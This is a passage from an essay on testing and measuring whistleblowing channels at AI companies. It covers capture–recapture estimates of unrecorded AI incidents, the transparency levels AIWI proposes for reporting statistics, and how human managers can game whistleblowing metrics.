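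Channels for outside researchers can be tested with real reports instead of invented ones, because researchers already find real flaws. A group of them could agree to log the date of each report, the first human reply, the decision and the fix. These tests would not take the company's staff away from real problems. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which got only an automated reply, was in effect one such test. Fifty logged reports to each company would allow a fair comparison if the flaws were of similar kinds.

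Regulators could run tests as well. Soltes suggests that the FBI call companies' hotlines before prosecutors give the companies credit for having one. California's Office of Emergency Services could test large AI developers' channels in the same way, since SB 53 requires them to have an anonymous one. Such a test would not show whether employees know about the channel or dare to use it, because the tester already knows where it is and doesn't risk losing a job by using it.

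### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Early arrival and the reporting rate both depend on knowing how many problems there were. Capture–recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

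With two lists of incidents, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number that appear on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 are on both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all incidents, its 200 incidents imply a total of 1,000 (300 × 200 / 60). Together the databases record 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are on neither list.

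Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by roughly 200 in either direction, and the assumptions behind it can cause much larger errors. The most important assumption is that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they rely on the same news. They will probably both include a widely reported chatbot scandal, and may both miss an error in a small town's benefits system. Databases also share cases. For example, AIAAIC has submitted some to the AI Incident Database.

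When two lists share sources, their overlap is too large and the estimate of the total is too small. If the true total were 2,000, two independent lists of 300 and 200 incidents would share about 30. If both lists instead relied on newspapers, and this doubled the overlap to 60, the formula would give 1,000, half the true number.

Mistakes in matching usually have the opposite effect. If one database calls an incident "hospital software error" and the other names the product, a researcher may not realise that both entries describe the same incident. Missing 20 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500. The databases must also use the same definitions, since a controversy that only AIAAIC would accept can't be on both lists.

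Some incidents have no chance of appearing on any list, such as an unfair credit score that nobody traces to an algorithm. The formula can't count these, so its result is best read as an estimate, probably a low one, of the incidents that could have become public.

No published capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents appears to exist. Researchers could attempt a rough one from the databases, but they would first have to match entries that describe the same incident. Jiao and colleagues combined three of the databases in their study of harm to children. Their counts for the three sources add up exactly to the total, so each case is counted under only one source, and readers can't work out how many cases appeared in more than one database.

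The method would have fewer problems if a company used it on its own products. Suppose users report 50 different flaws in a year, and staff who review randomly chosen conversations find 40, including ten that users also reported. The estimated total is 200 flaws (50 × 40 / 10), of which the reporting channel has found about a quarter. The reviewers don't rely on the news or on users' complaints, so the two lists are more independent than two databases are. The estimate would probably still be too low, because both users and reviewers find common flaws more easily.

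### What AI companies publish

AIWI divides openness about whistleblowing into levels. At Level 1, a company publishes its full policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as:

- how many reports it received and resolved, and what changed as a result;
- how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of reporters later left;
- how satisfied reporters were, and how many appealed;
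- what share of reports were anonymous;
- whether staff know about, understand and trust the system.

Transformer noted in December 2025 that OpenAI, then the only major AI company that had made its policy public, had not committed to Level 2. Anthropic published its policy soon afterwards and, according to AIWI, became the first frontier developer to promise publicly to monitor and review its system. Anthropic promised both internal and external reviews but did not specify what they will measure. AIWI says Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it published the results.

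The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) assessed eight companies and gave each a zero for regularly measuring outcomes, speed and retaliation. As in the institute's 2026 index, a zero may mean only that the institute found no information.

Companies in other industries commonly publish statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so, mostly in their annual reports. The International Chamber of Commerce encourages the practice in its guidelines. Large AI developers should already have some of the figures, because SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of certain reports.

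AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. That is a good argument for publishing policies, but statistics about reports can identify people when the numbers are small. Suppose a company announces that it received six safety reports in a year and that one of them, about tests for biological risks, led to a delayed launch. If only four people run those tests, their manager may guess who reported. Leaving out the detail may not be enough. If a company says it received 12 reports, 11 of them about harassment, anyone can work out that one was about something else.

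A company can reduce this risk by combining several years, using broad categories and giving small numbers as "fewer than five", but each of these makes the figures less useful. A three-year total, for example, might hide that reports stopped after a reporter lost her job. An outside auditor could examine the exact numbers in confidence and state publicly whether the company had described them fairly. Percentages also need care when there are few reports. If there are seven, a single case changes the substantiation rate by 14 percentage points.

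A company can easily meet a target of zero reports by not telling staff about its hotline or by making them uncomfortable about using it. In the NAVEX article *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams told them their goal was to have no reports. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

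Managers rewarded for more reports could log every trivial complaint. A target for speed encourages staff to close cases early or pass them to another department. NAVEX warns that cases marked closed on the day they arrive are often still under investigation elsewhere. Staff with a target substantiation rate could move doubtful cases into the "insufficient information" category, which doesn't count towards the rate.

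Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one. Closing cases early reduces the average time to close a case, but it may also lower the substantiation rate and annoy reporters, which a satisfaction survey would pick up. A company could also avoid tying bonuses to the figures, fix its definitions before the year begins, and have an auditor reopen a random sample of closed cases. If the auditor reopened 30 cases and found that staff had wrongly dismissed six, the company would know its investigations had a problem, even if its response times were good.
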